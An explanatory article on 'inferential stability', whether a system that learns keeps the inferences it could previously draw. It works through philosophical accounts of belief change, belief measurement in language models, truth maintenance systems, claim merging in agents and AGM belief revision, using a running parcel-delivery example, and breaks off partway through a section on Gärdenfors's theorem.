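# Inferential stability: whether a system that learns keeps the inferences it could draw before

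## What the condition says and what it leaves open

Inferential stability is a possible property of a system that stores beliefs, draws conclusions from them and keeps learning. The system could be a person, a database program that reasons from its entries, or a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It is inferentially stable if, after a later update, it can still draw every inference that it could previously draw by a valid rule. The update may be one new fact or a whole round of retraining.

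"Inferential stability" is not an established term. Philosophers discuss much of the subject as diachronic coherence, or how beliefs held at different times ought to fit together. Computer scientists have approached it as truth maintenance, as the "ripple effects" of a changed fact, or as regression after an update. Learning ought to add to what a system can do, or correct it. But many systems put new lessons in the same store as old ones, and the worry behind all this work is that a lesson about one subject may spoil the reasoning about another.

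### The condition in words and symbols

A derivation is a chain of steps from premises to a conclusion, where some rule licenses each step. Let S be the system, t a time and t′ any later time. Let p and q be propositions, a proposition being what a sentence expresses, so that "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. And let G(p, q, r, t) mean that S, starting from p at time t, gets to q by rule r. S is inferentially stable if the following holds for every p, q and r and every such pair of times:

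if r is valid and G(p, q, r, t), then G(p, q, r′, t′) for some valid rule r′.

The later rule r′ need not be r, since a system that has found a shorter route to the same conclusion can still reach it. An auditor who wants to check the reasoning as well as the result might insist on r. If an inference needs several premises, p is all of them joined by "and".

"Starting from p" covers both believing p and supposing it for the sake of argument. The condition therefore requires S to remain able to infer q from p, but not to keep believing q. If S later gives up both p and q, it can still be stable.

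The condition is also weaker than it may look in other respects. A system that could never infer anything satisfies it trivially, as does a system that never learns. S may gain inferences and lose invalid ones, which is part of the purpose of learning. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) describes a much more demanding standard, taken from one philosophical account of belief, under which a language model believes p only if it has high confidence in p, believes everything that follows logically from p, and believes nothing that implies the opposite. Infinitely many things follow from p, so no finite reasoner could work through them all. Inferential stability concerns only the consequences that S could already infer.

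A formal rule, such as modus ponens (from p and "if p then q", infer q), is valid by its form alone. Nothing that anybody learns can make it invalid, although a system may well stop using it. A material rule, such as "whatever is a penguin is a bird", holds because of how the world is, so a system has to learn it and may have good reason to give it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) gives an example of a material rule that can stop holding: from "this is gold" one may infer "this is worth less per ounce than platinum", but only as long as gold is the cheaper metal. S therefore has to keep a material link only while the rule holds.

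One can also write the material rule as an extra premise, so that every inference uses only formal rules. The two approaches mostly give the same results, but they differ when a system acts on a rule without ever stating it, as neural networks often do.

Other inferences are reasonable given present information, but a sensible reasoner would withdraw them if certain new information arrived. Philosophers call these inferences defeasible. They are not strictly valid, so withdrawing one for a good reason does not violate the condition.

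### A parcel from Lyon

Suppose a shop runs a program that answers customers' questions about deliveries. On Monday the program accepts p, "this parcel left Lyon today", and it has the rule that parcels from Lyon arrive in two days. A customer asks when the parcel will come, and the program answers q, "on Wednesday". On Tuesday the program learns something, and the table gives four possible updates. Parcels from Lille take four days.

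| Tuesday's update | Still accepts p? | Still gets from p to q? | Still answers "Wednesday"? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel left Lille, not Lyon | No | Yes | No | Premise loss |
| A new policy on returns | Yes | No | No | Link loss |
| The parcel left Lille, but "Wednesday" is already in the program's notes | No | Yes | Yes | Conclusion kept without its premise |
| A strike has closed the Lyon depot | Yes | Yes, if there is no strike | No | Justified withdrawal |

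In premise loss, the derivation fails because the system no longer accepts a premise. The link is intact, which the shop can check by asking when the parcel would have come if it had left Lyon. (Philosophers call the disposition to accept q on coming to accept p a conditional belief.) In link loss, which is the only one of the two that violates inferential stability, the derivation fails although the system still accepts the premises. The program still accepts that the parcel left Lyon, and may even be able to state the two-day rule, but it no longer combines the two.

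The program keeps answering "Wednesday" about a parcel from Lille because it stored that conclusion on Monday without recording where it came from. This is a different fault from inferential instability, and a system can be inferentially stable while holding many such outdated conclusions.

After the strike, the program behaves just as it would after link loss. It accepts that the parcel left Lyon but no longer answers "Wednesday". The difference lies in what else the program has learned. The rule "Parcels from Lyon arrive in two days" only ever applied to ordinary days, so a strike is a reason to set it aside, while a new returns policy is not. A tester who only compares the answers before and after an update therefore cannot tell whether the cause is premise loss, link loss or a justified change of answer.

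Everyday talk about what a system "knows" confuses several of these matters. Training can't affect whether modus ponens is valid, which is a question of logic, but it can change whether the program is disposed to apply modus ponens to parcels. The program's acceptance of the premise can change while that disposition stays the same, and "Wednesday" can remain in its notes whether or not either changes. The meaning of a sentence can also change. If the shop names a new warehouse "Lyon", the retrained program may print the same sentence about parcels from Lyon, but "Lyon" may no longer refer to the French city.

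### Stored beliefs, derived beliefs and language models

These distinctions are easy to draw for a program with a list of entries, but a language model has no such list. It consists largely of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. During training, the model predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a passage of text, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. Fine-tuning changes the weights again by training the model further on new data, such as answers that people have rated. Model editing is a targeted change to the weights, meant to alter one stored fact without affecting the rest.

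Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies an old distinction to such networks. People have most of their beliefs even while asleep. Philosophers call these beliefs dispositional, and they call a belief occurrent while it is active. On this account, a network's weights encode its dispositional beliefs, and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, encode its occurrent ones.

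Even a dispositional belief need not be stored individually. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than 9, fewer than 10 and so on, but can hardly have stored each of these beliefs separately. On a common view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) traces to Daniel Dennett, such a person explicitly believes only that there are eight and implicitly believes whatever can be swiftly derived from that. In Chalmers's simpler example, a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q.

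Swiftness comes in degrees, and the definition doesn't say how swift an inference must be. If a model used to give the arrival date at once and now needs a page of written reasoning to find it, the definition doesn't settle whether the model has kept the inference. A tester has to set a limit on time or text and use the same one before and after the update, and a different limit can give a different verdict.

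Whether a system keeps its inferences also depends on how it stores its beliefs. If a cartographer moves a mountain north on a map, its distances from the river, the coast and the oasis all change at once. If someone changes the sentence "the peak is 15 km north of the river" to "20 km", no other sentence changes, and the consequences have to be inferred one by one. A system that stores its beliefs as a map can hardly lose the links between them, because the links are part of the map. Storing beliefs as sentences makes the links easy to lose and also allows contradictions, which are hard to represent on a map. Philosophers disagree about which of the two the human mind resembles, and a trained network may not closely resemble either.

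Before a tester can call anything link loss, the tester has to know that the model still accepts the premise. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a way to measure this from the probabilities that the model gives to possible replies. Put the question "Is it the case that p?" to the model. Add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting and call the sum as(p); do the same for all the ways of dissenting and call it ds(p). The model's credence in p, its degree of belief, is then

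cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If a model assigns probability 0.6 to various forms of "yes", 0.2 to various forms of "no" and the rest to evasions, its credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Excluding evasions is useful because a model that has learned to decline a question may still have the answer. The method does not work for a model that can lie.

The alternative is to look inside the model with a probe, a small classifier trained to tell from the model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, liken this to telling from a brain scan alone whether someone believes a claim. Probing is easy to get wrong. In earlier work, they tested probes that scored over 80% on common facts. When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, where guessing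 would score 50%. The probes had evidently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself.

It is already hard to say what an internal state stands for in one fixed model, and retraining makes it harder. When a probe gives a new reading after an update, the model's belief may have changed, or the same pattern of activity may now stand for something else. Researchers may have to fit a new probe before they can tell which.

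### Whether stability is a fair demand

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for counting an internal state of a language model as a belief. The state should be accurate where one would expect the model to be right, coherent with the model's other beliefs, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. All four concern the model at a single time. They considered adding a requirement that applies across times but decided against it for now.

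Herrmann and Levinstein have several reasons. Philosophers accept constraints on beliefs at one time much more widely than constraints across times, so attributing beliefs may be useful even where the constraints across times don't hold. When they wrote, nobody had made a sophisticated attempt to compare a model's beliefs at different times with probes, and they want their criteria to follow what engineers can measure. Most users also deal with a model whose weights are frozen. Herrmann and Levinstein think an advanced model should be "fairly stable" under some fine-tuning, but they find it far from clear what sort of stability is desirable while training is still changing the weights. They are more willing to ask for stability within a single conversation.

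The best-known rule for changing beliefs over time is conditionalization. If P₀ gives someone's initial degrees of belief and E is everything they then learn, their new degrees of belief should be P₁(·) = P₀(· | E), the old ones assuming E. A reasoner who follows this rule keeps every certain link. If P₀(q | p) = 1, then P₁(q | p) = P₀(q | p and E) = 1, as long as p and E had some chance of being true together. Links that were only probable can be lost. Suppose 95 of every 100 parcels from Lyon arrive in two days, but none sent during a strike do. News of a strike then lowers the probability of "Wednesday", given "left Lyon on Monday", from 0.95 to 0, which is the justified withdrawal in the table.

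So anyone who is rationally required to conditionalize is also required to be inferentially stable about certainties. But several philosophers deny that rationality requires people to conditionalize. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Richard Pettigrew, who holds that there are good arguments for *planning* to conditionalize but none showing that it is irrational to fail to carry out the plan. They also refer to David Christensen and Brian Hedden for other arguments in this direction.

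Hedden's *Time-slice rationality* goes furthest. It argues that when we ask whether someone is rational, the relation between that person today and the same person yesterday is not importantly different from the relation between two people. In the shop example, the program before Tuesday's update and the program after it are like two clerks, only one of whom can work out the delivery date. That is unfortunate, but neither clerk is irrational. Opponents object that this view lets people throw away evidence without fault and treats some plainly irrational thinkers as ideal. Abelard Podgorski objected that reasoning takes time and has to meet requirements that span time. Hedden's *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* finds Podgorski's cases unconvincing but allows that there might be requirements on processes such as reasoning, provided they derive from more basic requirements on single moments.

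Part of inferential stability can be derived in that way. Hofweber and colleagues argue that norms across time do not yet apply to language models, because fine-tuning and editing are things outsiders do to a model, and because it is unclear what would count as evidence for such norms. They argue that norms at a time do apply, at least to models trained to be truthful, however the model got into its present state. If the updated program accepts that the parcel left Lyon on Monday and accepts the two-day rule, but denies that the parcel will come on Wednesday, then it is incoherent on Tuesday. We can tell this without knowing what it accepted on Monday.

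If the program merely answers "I don't know", there is no contradiction. Calling the answer a mistake would require a stronger norm, such as Nick Zangwill's claim, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that it is part of the essence of belief that someone who believes P and believes that P implies Q should believe Q. If the program never stated the Lyon rule but only acted on it, and has now lost the habit, its state on Tuesday may be faultless by itself, and only a comparison with Monday reveals the loss. A follower of Hedden would not call this a failure of rationality. Such cases could be a large share of the losses in networks that seldom state their rules.

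Hannes Leitgeb, by contrast, argues in *The Humean Thesis on Belief* that rational belief corresponds to a *stably* high degree of belief, roughly one that stays high as further information comes in. Leitgeb argues this partly on practical grounds, because people act, reason and make assertions on the basis of their beliefs, and could not do so if those beliefs changed with every new observation or supposition. Staffel (2016), who examines the theory critically, credits it with reconciling three assumptions that had seemed to conflict: that beliefs should be consistent, that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, and that a rational person believes whatever they are sufficiently confident of.

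Inferential stability does not follow directly from this thesis, though. Leitgeb's stability belongs to the belief q, while the condition protects the link from p to q. Leitgeb is also concerned with what happens when a believer takes in information, and a round of fine-tuning may be closer to surgery. Still, the thesis gives us a reason to think that some steadiness is part of what belief is for. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Leitgeb when they suggest that, within a conversation, new information should not generally make a model drop certain of its beliefs.

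Stability also matters for practical reasons that do not depend on any of this. If any update can break any inferential link, a test run on Monday is no longer reliable evidence about the program after an update on Tuesday. Chalmers proposes "reason logging", a record of which of a system's attitudes support which others. Someone reading Monday's log on Tuesday would be misled if those supports had disappeared unnoticed. Herrmann and Levinstein expect the question to matter more once models have lasting memories or change their weights while in use.

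This argument does not support the condition in its strict form. People forget how to do long division, and losing one obscure inference in ten thousand would not be a reason to scrap a program. Users need a system to keep most of its inferences, especially the important ones. The strict condition is best treated as an ideal for measuring how far a system falls short.

### If every update changes what the words mean

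One objection is that the condition may have nothing to apply to. Many philosophers hold that a word's meaning depends on the inferences people make with it. If it depends on all of them, as meaning holism claims, then a change in the meaning of one word changes the meanings of all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a chain of connections from "squirrel" to "animal", then to "koala" and "Australia". On this view, when the program learns its new policy on returns, "Lyon" and "Wednesday" take on slightly different meanings. The sentences for p and q look the same on Tuesday as they did on Monday, but they express different propositions, so there is no longer any link from p to q for the program to keep or lose.

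Even a single inference relies on an ambiguity if the program did not already believe the conclusion, because adding the conclusion changes the meanings of the words in the premises.

The usual argument for holism has two premises. The first is that some of a word's inferential connections belong to its meaning, and the second is that if some do, all do. Atomists deny the first premise and say, for example, that "cat" means what it does because of its causal ties to cats. Molecularists deny the second. They say, for example, that the meaning of "kill" depends only on its connections to "cause" and "die", so an update would change that meaning only if it changed those connections. Molecularists must explain which connections belong to a word's meaning, and how to do that has been controversial since W. V. Quine attacked the idea of truth by meaning alone in 1951.

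In *Holism*, Block (1998) mentions three replies that holists can give: they can speak of meanings as more or less similar instead of the same, split meaning into two factors, or accept that changing one's beliefs and changing one's meanings are not really different. Holists who give the last reply give up on inferential stability. The first reply would fit a graded version of the condition fairly well, but similarity of meaning is hard to define. If we call two speakers' meanings of "cat" similar because both believe that cats are mammals, we assume that they mean the same by "mammal".

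The two-factor reply fares better. It separates a word's role in a particular thinker's reasoning, which may shift with every lesson, from what the word refers to, and hence when sentences containing it are true. "The parcel left Lyon on Monday" is true under the same circumstances before and after the program learns about returns, and one can identify p by those circumstances. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore challenged the holist to explain what connects the two factors, and why a word could not have the inferential role of "water" and refer to the number four. Many of the theories of mental content in Chalmers's survey suggest part of an answer, since they let content depend both on how a system uses a state and on what in the world the state carries information about.

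Akeel Bilgrami's alternative is to count only the beliefs that matter in a given conversation. Someone who offers a guest sugar with coffee needs to share the guest's belief that sugar is sweet, but few other beliefs about sugar. Similarly, only a few beliefs matter for a question about one parcel, and they don't include beliefs about a returns policy.

Perhaps the most useful reply is that meaning can depend on all of a speaker's beliefs without changing whenever one of them does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* give the example of "mug". Suppose the word refers to whatever objects make most of a person's "mug" beliefs true. Those objects stay the same when the person comes to believe that a favourite mug is in the study rather than the kitchen. Similarly, a rounded average depends on every number in a list but stays the same through most changes to the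 list. If meaning works like that, most updates leave the meanings of p and q unchanged.

Most updates leave the meanings of words alone, but some change them, and then a tester may wonder whether the system has lost an inferential link or is using a word in a new sense. Philosophers have not agreed on a criterion for telling these apart. Chalmers has argued that there must be one, because the norms for revising beliefs have exceptions that only a change of meaning could explain. Topey argues that this is incorrect and that a principled criterion is hard to find. In practice, a tester can check the system's answers to related questions. If "Lyon" has become the name of a warehouse, the program will probably also stop placing Lyon in France and giving its population, whereas a program that has only lost the delivery inference will still get those right. This rule of thumb could fail if an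 update damages many links at once.

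## Programs that record the reasons for each belief

A program can protect its inferences by recording each one. Programs that do this are called truth maintenance systems. The first program with that name came from Jon Doyle's 1978 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which he published in 1979. McAllester (1990) wrote in *Truth Maintenance* that the thesis mattered more for the idea of giving the upkeep of beliefs to a separate module than for any particular mechanism.

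Such a system has two parts, a reasoner and a store. The reasoner holds knowledge about the subject, such as parcels, and draws conclusions. For each conclusion, it sends the store a justification, which is a note that the conclusion follows from certain premises. The store uses all the justifications so far to work out what the program should believe, without looking inside the sentences. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) gives the example of a reasoner that gets Q(a) from P(a) and "for every x, if P(x) then Q(x)" by matching the shapes of the two formulas. The store receives one symbol for each of the three formulas, with no internal structure, and a note that the symbols for the two premises together yield the symbol for the conclusion.

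### Labelling beliefs IN and OUT

In Doyle's 1979 design, every statement has a node, which is labeled IN if the program believes the statement and OUT if it does not. OUT means only the absence of belief, so a statement and its negation can both be OUT.

A justification contains two lists of nodes, an IN list and an OUT list. It is valid when every node on the IN list is IN and every node on the OUT list is OUT. A node is IN when it has at least one valid justification. A premise has a justification with two empty lists, which is always valid. The OUT list lets a program assume things by default. Doyle (1983), in *Some Theories of Reasoned Assumptions*, reads such a justification as "A without B gives C", meaning that the program should adopt C if A holds and B does not.

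The shop's delivery program from the previous section could use six nodes.

| Node | Statement | Justification | Monday | Lyon withdrawn | Lyon restored, strike reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | The parcel left Lyon on Monday | Premise | IN | OUT | IN |
| T | The parcel has a French tracking number | Premise | IN | IN | IN |
| S | A strike has closed the Lyon depot | None at first | OUT | OUT | IN |
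| W | The parcel will arrive on Wednesday | L without S | IN | OUT | OUT |
| D | The driver needs space for it on Wednesday | W | IN | OUT | OUT |
| F | The parcel was posted in France | L; separately, T | IN | IN | IN |

On Monday F has two valid justifications. The store picks one of them, say the one from L, as F's current support. On Tuesday a clerk discovers that the parcel left Lille and withdraws L. The store then relabels the nodes as follows:

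1. It marks L OUT and follows the justifications forward to every node whose current support leads back to L. These are W, D and F.
2. It suspends the labels of those three nodes.
3. It looks for a valid justification for each that does not depend on a suspended node. F has one, from T, and becomes IN again with T as its support. W has none and goes OUT, and D goes OUT with it.

The third step has to exclude circular support. Suppose the reasoner had also recorded that D gives W, because drivers' schedules are usually right. With L gone, W and D could both stay IN, each supporting the other, and every justification would still be satisfied. Doyle's system therefore labels a belief IN only if its chain of support does not depend on the belief itself.

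The justification from L to W stays in the store while both nodes are OUT. If the clerk was wrong and L becomes IN again, so do W and D, without any new reasoning. When the news of a strike arrives, W goes OUT although L is still IN. This looks the same as link loss from the answers alone, but the justification shows that S is responsible. A new policy on returns would add its own nodes without changing these six.

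The same records help when beliefs conflict. Suppose the customer reports on Thursday that nothing came on Wednesday, which contradicts W. Simpler programs undo their most recent choice, even if it is unrelated to the problem. Doyle's system uses dependency-directed backtracking, which traces the contradiction back through the justifications to the assumptions behind it. An assumption is a node that is IN partly because some other node is OUT. Here the only assumption is W, which relies on the absence of a strike. The system removes the contradiction by adding a justification for S, and W goes OUT.

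This repair is consistent but rather rash. The program now believes there is a strike, though nobody has reported one, because a strike was the only exception on W's list. Where several assumptions contributed, the store also has to select which one to reject, a choice that formal theories of belief revision are meant to constrain.

De Kleer shows how much computation the records save in a toy puzzle with three unknowns, each either 0 or 1, where every value requires computing the factorial of a number around 100,000. Trying all eight combinations takes 24 factorials, and undoing the latest choice each time takes 14. A program that keeps its earlier results and the reasons for its failures can avoid eight of those 14, leaving one for each value of each unknown.

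### Labelling beliefs with the assumptions that suffice

De Kleer had been writing programs that find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program needs to compare hypotheses that contradict each other, but Doyle's design keeps only one consistent set of beliefs at a time and makes it hard to return to an earlier set. De Kleer's alternative, the assumption-based truth maintenance system, labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions it follows from, instead of with IN or OUT.

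The basic version has no OUT lists, so in the parcel example we replace S with a node O, "the Lyon depot is open". Let A1 be the decision to trust the record of the parcel's departure, A2 the decision to trust the tracking number, and A3 the decision to assume that the depot is open.

| Node | Sets of assumptions that suffice |
|---|---|
| L | {A1} |
| T | {A2} |
| O | {A3} |
| W | {A1, A3} |
| D | {A1, A3} |
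| F | {A1} or {A2} |

A conclusion holds under given assumptions if they include every member of at least one of the assumption sets recorded for it. On Monday the program assumes A1, A2 and A3, and everything holds. When the clerk finds that the parcel left Lille, the program checks what holds under A2 and A3. These include {A2}, so F still holds, but they do not include {A1, A3}, so W and D no longer hold. The labels in the store stay the same, and the program can reason about "if it had left Lyon" and "since it left Lille" side by side.

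News of a strike does change the labels. The store records {A3} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that leads to a contradiction, and deletes every set that contains A3. This leaves O, W and D with empty labels, while F keeps both of its sets.

De Kleer requires a label to meet four conditions. Each set in it must suffice for the conclusion, and none may lead to a contradiction. Any other consistent set that suffices must contain one of the listed sets. No listed set may contain another, which is why {A1, A2} does not appear beside F.

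The store computes the label for a conclusion with two premises by merging each set in one premise's label with each set in the other's. In one of de Kleer's examples, the label of "x + y = 1" contains {A, B} and {B, C, D}, the label of "x = 1" contains {A, C} and {D, E}, and {A, B, E} is a nogood. The reasoner infers "y = 0" from the two equations. Merging their sets gives {A, B, C}, {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, D, E} and {B, C, D, E}. The store drops {A, B, C, D} because it contains {A, B, C}, and {A, B, D, E} because it contains the nogood. The label for "y = 0" is left with {A, B, C} and {B, C, D, E}.

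Contradictions disrupt reasoning less under this scheme. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, and Doyle's system must remove any contradiction before it can continue. Suppose that assumption A gives b, assumption C gives d, and A and C together give e. If b and d are found to be incompatible, de Kleer's store removes only e, which needed both assumptions, and the program can still reason from A and from C separately.

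### What the record guarantees

McAllester specifies a general truth maintenance system without OUT lists, in which a user can add a rule but never remove one. Such a system is inferentially stable because it keeps all its earlier justifications, including any chain of them that led from p to q. New information may show that the assumptions behind p are contradictory, and de Kleer's system then stops deriving q from them, but it stops deriving p from them too. With OUT lists, a system can stop believing q while it still believes p, but only because of an exception that somebody wrote into the justification.

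A truth maintenance system protects only the inferences already in the store, not all those that the reasoner could make. Suppose a programmer accidentally breaks the part of the reasoner that applies the two-day rule. Every parcel already in the store keeps its link to a delivery date, but no new parcel gets one. The program has lost inferences that it could have drawn on Monday, even though its records are intact.

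Interrupted work leaves a similar gap. Suppose the reasoner has derived W from L, but a contradiction makes it abandon L before it has derived F. If L later returns, W returns with it, but F does not, because the reasoner never recorded a derivation of it. Starting the reasoner again from L would fill the gap but repeat work. De Kleer designed a protocol between reasoner and store to avoid both problems.

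The store may also miss conclusions that follow from its contents. McAllester's example is a pair of rules, "if P then Q" and "if not P then Q". Q must be true whether or not P is, but a store that applies one rule at a time, starting from what it already contains, never derives Q. The design deliberately gives up completeness for speed. Missing Q does not violate inferential stability, because the system could not infer it before either.

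The store also does not check whether a justification is good. Doyle writes of such rules that "questions of soundness do not enter into the discussion", because their purpose is to reach conclusions that the premises do not strictly imply. In one of Doyle's examples, the program assumes that Republicans are not pacifists and that Quakers are, in each case only if it has no information to the contrary. For a Quaker who is a Republican, the store can satisfy both rules by accepting either conclusion and leaving the other OUT, and the justifications do not determine which. In another paper of the same year, Doyle (1983) called "reason maintenance" a "less deceptive name" than "truth maintenance".

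A truth maintenance system can't use reasons that were never recorded in its store. If a clerk works out "Wednesday" from the Lyon departure and types it in as a premise, the store has no link from L to W. "Wednesday" then stays in place when L is withdrawn, even though the clerk inferred it from L. The system prevents this only if every inference goes through the reasoner.

De Kleer's labels can also take a lot of time and memory. Suppose a parcel passes through 20 depots, and each has two independent scanners, either of which is enough to confirm that the parcel passed. The conclusion that it passed through all 20 depots needs one scanner from each, so its label contains 2²⁰ sets, or just over a million, even though there are only 41 justifications behind it. McAllester points out that de Kleer's method can take exponential time and memory to answer a single question, whereas a store that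 only propagates IN and OUT through rules of this kind needs time proportional to their total size.

De Kleer considered the method practical even with 1,000 assumptions, because only a cleverly constructed problem would make the store go through every possible set of them. McAllester replied that the exponential worst case is easy to produce, even with simple rules and no circular chains, but accepted that labels computed in advance answer questions faster when they stay small. Labels also give the smallest sets of assumptions that support a conclusion, which the method that takes less computation does not. These sets are useful for finding the fewest faults that could explain a broken circuit.

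### When the rule itself changes

Suppose the carrier slows down, and parcels from Lyon now take three days. The store still contains the justification "L without S gives W". Since L is IN and S is OUT, the program follows this recorded link and still answers "Wednesday", which is now wrong. The two-day rule was used to write the justification but does not appear in it, so the clerk has no node to withdraw.

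The remedy is to give the rule its own node. Let R be "parcels from Lyon arrive in two days", and let the justification be "L and R, without S, give W". Withdrawing R then makes W and D OUT and does not affect F. The justification is now a step from a general rule and a particular case to a conclusion, which is formally valid apart from the stated exception. Not every step can be turned into a premise, since a program with only premises would never derive anything, and formal rules are the natural ones to keep as steps.

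De Kleer recommends the same device. Adding an extra assumption to a justification, here A4, makes it retractable, and W's label becomes {A1, A3, A4}. Declaring A4 contradictory then retracts the justification. De Kleer calls this the only reasonable way, because deleting a justification outright can be enormously laborious. The store has to recompute the label of every conclusion that depends on it. If one of those conclusions was a contradiction, the store must also restore whatever it had discarded because of that contradiction, which could affect every label it holds.

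However, declaring A4 contradictory is permanent. If the carrier may return to two-day delivery, it would be better to leave A4 as it is and ask what holds without it.

An exception to a rule does not change the rule. In Doyle's example, a program assumes that each new bird can fly. When it learns that one bird cannot, it drops the assumption about that bird and continues to apply the rule to others. Likewise, a strike in Lyon leaves R in place for next week's parcels.

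How the programmer writes the rule down also affects how a later change to it looks. If R is a node, withdrawing it is plainly premise loss. If someone deletes a justification that relied on R without listing it, the program still accepts that the parcel left Lyon but no longer infers "Wednesday", and nothing in the store shows that the deletion was right. A careful programmer would therefore make a node for every rule that might change. But each node adds to the labels, and de Kleer admits that deciding which assumptions to create can be difficult.

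### Merging claims that used to be distinct

Some updates change which statements a program can tell apart. A database may replace two fields with one, or a summary may use one phrase for two different findings. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) examines how this affects derivations, using the example of an AI agent that helps someone called Oma renew a passport. The rules in the paper have premises and a conclusion but no OUT lists. Merging sorts claims into groups and rewrites every rule to mention only the groups.

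Alglave and Cousot prove that if q followed from p before a merge, then q's group follows from p's group afterwards. The danger is that merging may also add new conclusions. They call a set of rules stable under a merge if, for every rule and every way of replacing each of its premises with a claim from the same group, the original rules still yield the rule's conclusion or something in its group. They prove that merging adds no new conclusions, whatever facts the program starts from, exactly when the rules are stable.

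In a small counterexample about Oma's photograph, one rule takes the agent from "the picture has been observed" to "the picture is a candidate", and another from "the picture has been checked" to "the picture is usable". Nothing connects the two rules, so observing a picture does not make it usable. If the app displays both "candidate" and "checked" as "picture present", the rewritten rules lead from "observed" to "present" and from "present" to "usable", and the agent accepts a photograph that nobody has checked. The stability test detects the error because replacing "checked" with "candidate" in the second rule gives an inference from "candidate" to "usable", which the original rules do not support.

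A merge preserves old inferences, as inferential stability requires, but it can still ruin the agent's reasoning by adding bad ones. The old conclusions may also become vaguer. For example, an agent that could once infer that a picture was a candidate can now infer only that a picture is present.

Passing the test does not prevent contradictions. Suppose the app stores a clear scan and a blurred one as the same thumbnail. The program had good reasons to classify the clear scan as readable and the blurred one as unreadable. After the merge, it has reasons to classify the thumbnail as both readable and unreadable, although none of its original beliefs conflicted.

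A computer can run the test on a finite list of rules, but the work grows quickly. If no rule has more than a premises and no group has more than k claims, the number of cases to check is at most the number of rules times kᵃ. A program may not need every conclusion to survive exactly. Suppose two checks each establish that a picture is usable, and each yields its own certificate. Merging the checks mixes up the certificates and fails the general test, but it is harmless if the agent only asks whether the picture is usable. Alglave and Cousot show how to find the coarsest merge that keeps the answers to chosen questions exact. Finding this merge is fast when every rule has a single premise. With two premises per rule, even deciding whether one pair of claims can safely share a group is coNP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

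All this requires an explicit list of rules, which somebody has to supply, so the theorem does not apply directly to a language model.

Alglave and Cousot also point out that retraction alone does not stop an agent from acting on outdated evidence. Suppose the agent checks a draft of Oma's application and records that it is ready, and then Oma edits a required field. "The earlier draft passed the check" is still true, so a system like Doyle's has no reason to withdraw it. But it is no longer evidence that the current draft is ready, and the agent should not rely on it to submit the form. Their framework therefore checks separately, before each action, whether a later event has invalidated the evidence for that action. This check is equally important for the notes that language-model agents keep.

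## Rules for revising beliefs and the conditionals they preserve

A truth maintenance system can trace a contradiction to the assumptions behind it, but something else has to determine which assumption to drop. Since the 1980s, philosophers and computer scientists have looked for rules that such choices should follow. They usually study an ideal reasoner, which believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs and never runs out of time or memory. If even this reasoner must lose some conditional beliefs, it is unreasonable to require a program to keep all of its own.

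### The AGM theory of revision

The dominant theory is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set K of sentences, which includes every logical consequence of its members. Revising K by new information p gives another such set, K\*p. The usual list has eight postulates, but three are enough for most of what follows:

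- **Success:** K\*p contains p.
- **Consistency:** K\*p is consistent, unless p contradicts itself.
- **Preservation:** if p does not contradict K, then K\*p contains everything in K.

Revision always preserves formal inferences. If p logically implies q, then K\*p contains p by success, and therefore also q, whatever else the reasoner has learned. This stability comes from the idealization that a belief set contains all its logical consequences. *Logic of Belief Revision*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports Isaac Levi's view that K represents what someone is committed to believing, which is usually much more than they actually believe. The theory is therefore informative only about links that depend on the reasoner's other beliefs, such as the link from "left Lyon" to "Wednesday".

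When new information contradicts K, the postulates require little. Suppose a program has a thousand correct entries about parcels and learns that a customer listed as Dupont is really called Durand. It could delete everything except the new name and what follows from it. Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, point out that this "amnesic" policy satisfies all the AGM postulates. They quote Hans Rott, who calls it "a pure myth" that the theory rests on a principle of minimal change.

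To do better, the reasoner needs a ranking that determines which beliefs to give up first. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, so the reasoner generally gives up single facts before laws of nature. A program that followed this advice would give up one delivery record before the two-day rule.

Two reasoners can have the same beliefs but different rankings. In an example from the encyclopedia, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob believes that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party is against the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. A list of their earlier beliefs about the party and Smith would not have revealed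 this difference in their conditional beliefs.

### The Ramsey test and Gärdenfors's theorem

In a footnote written in 1929, Frank Ramsey suggested that people who argue about "if p, will q?" add p hypothetically to what they know and argue about q on that basis. Robert Stalnaker developed this into a general test in 1968. In AGM notation, the Ramsey test is:

a reasoner accepts "if p then q" exactly when K\*p contains q.

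The Ramsey test equates accepting a conditional sentence with having the corresponding conditional belief. For example, someone accepts "if the butler did not do it, the gardener did" exactly when learning that the butler is innocent would make them believe that the gardener is guilty.

In 1986 Gärdenfors proved that, except in trivial cases, we cannot put these conditional sentences into K along with all the others and have Preservation apply to them too. Preservation would then require a reasoner to keep every conditional belief whenever new information did not contradict K.

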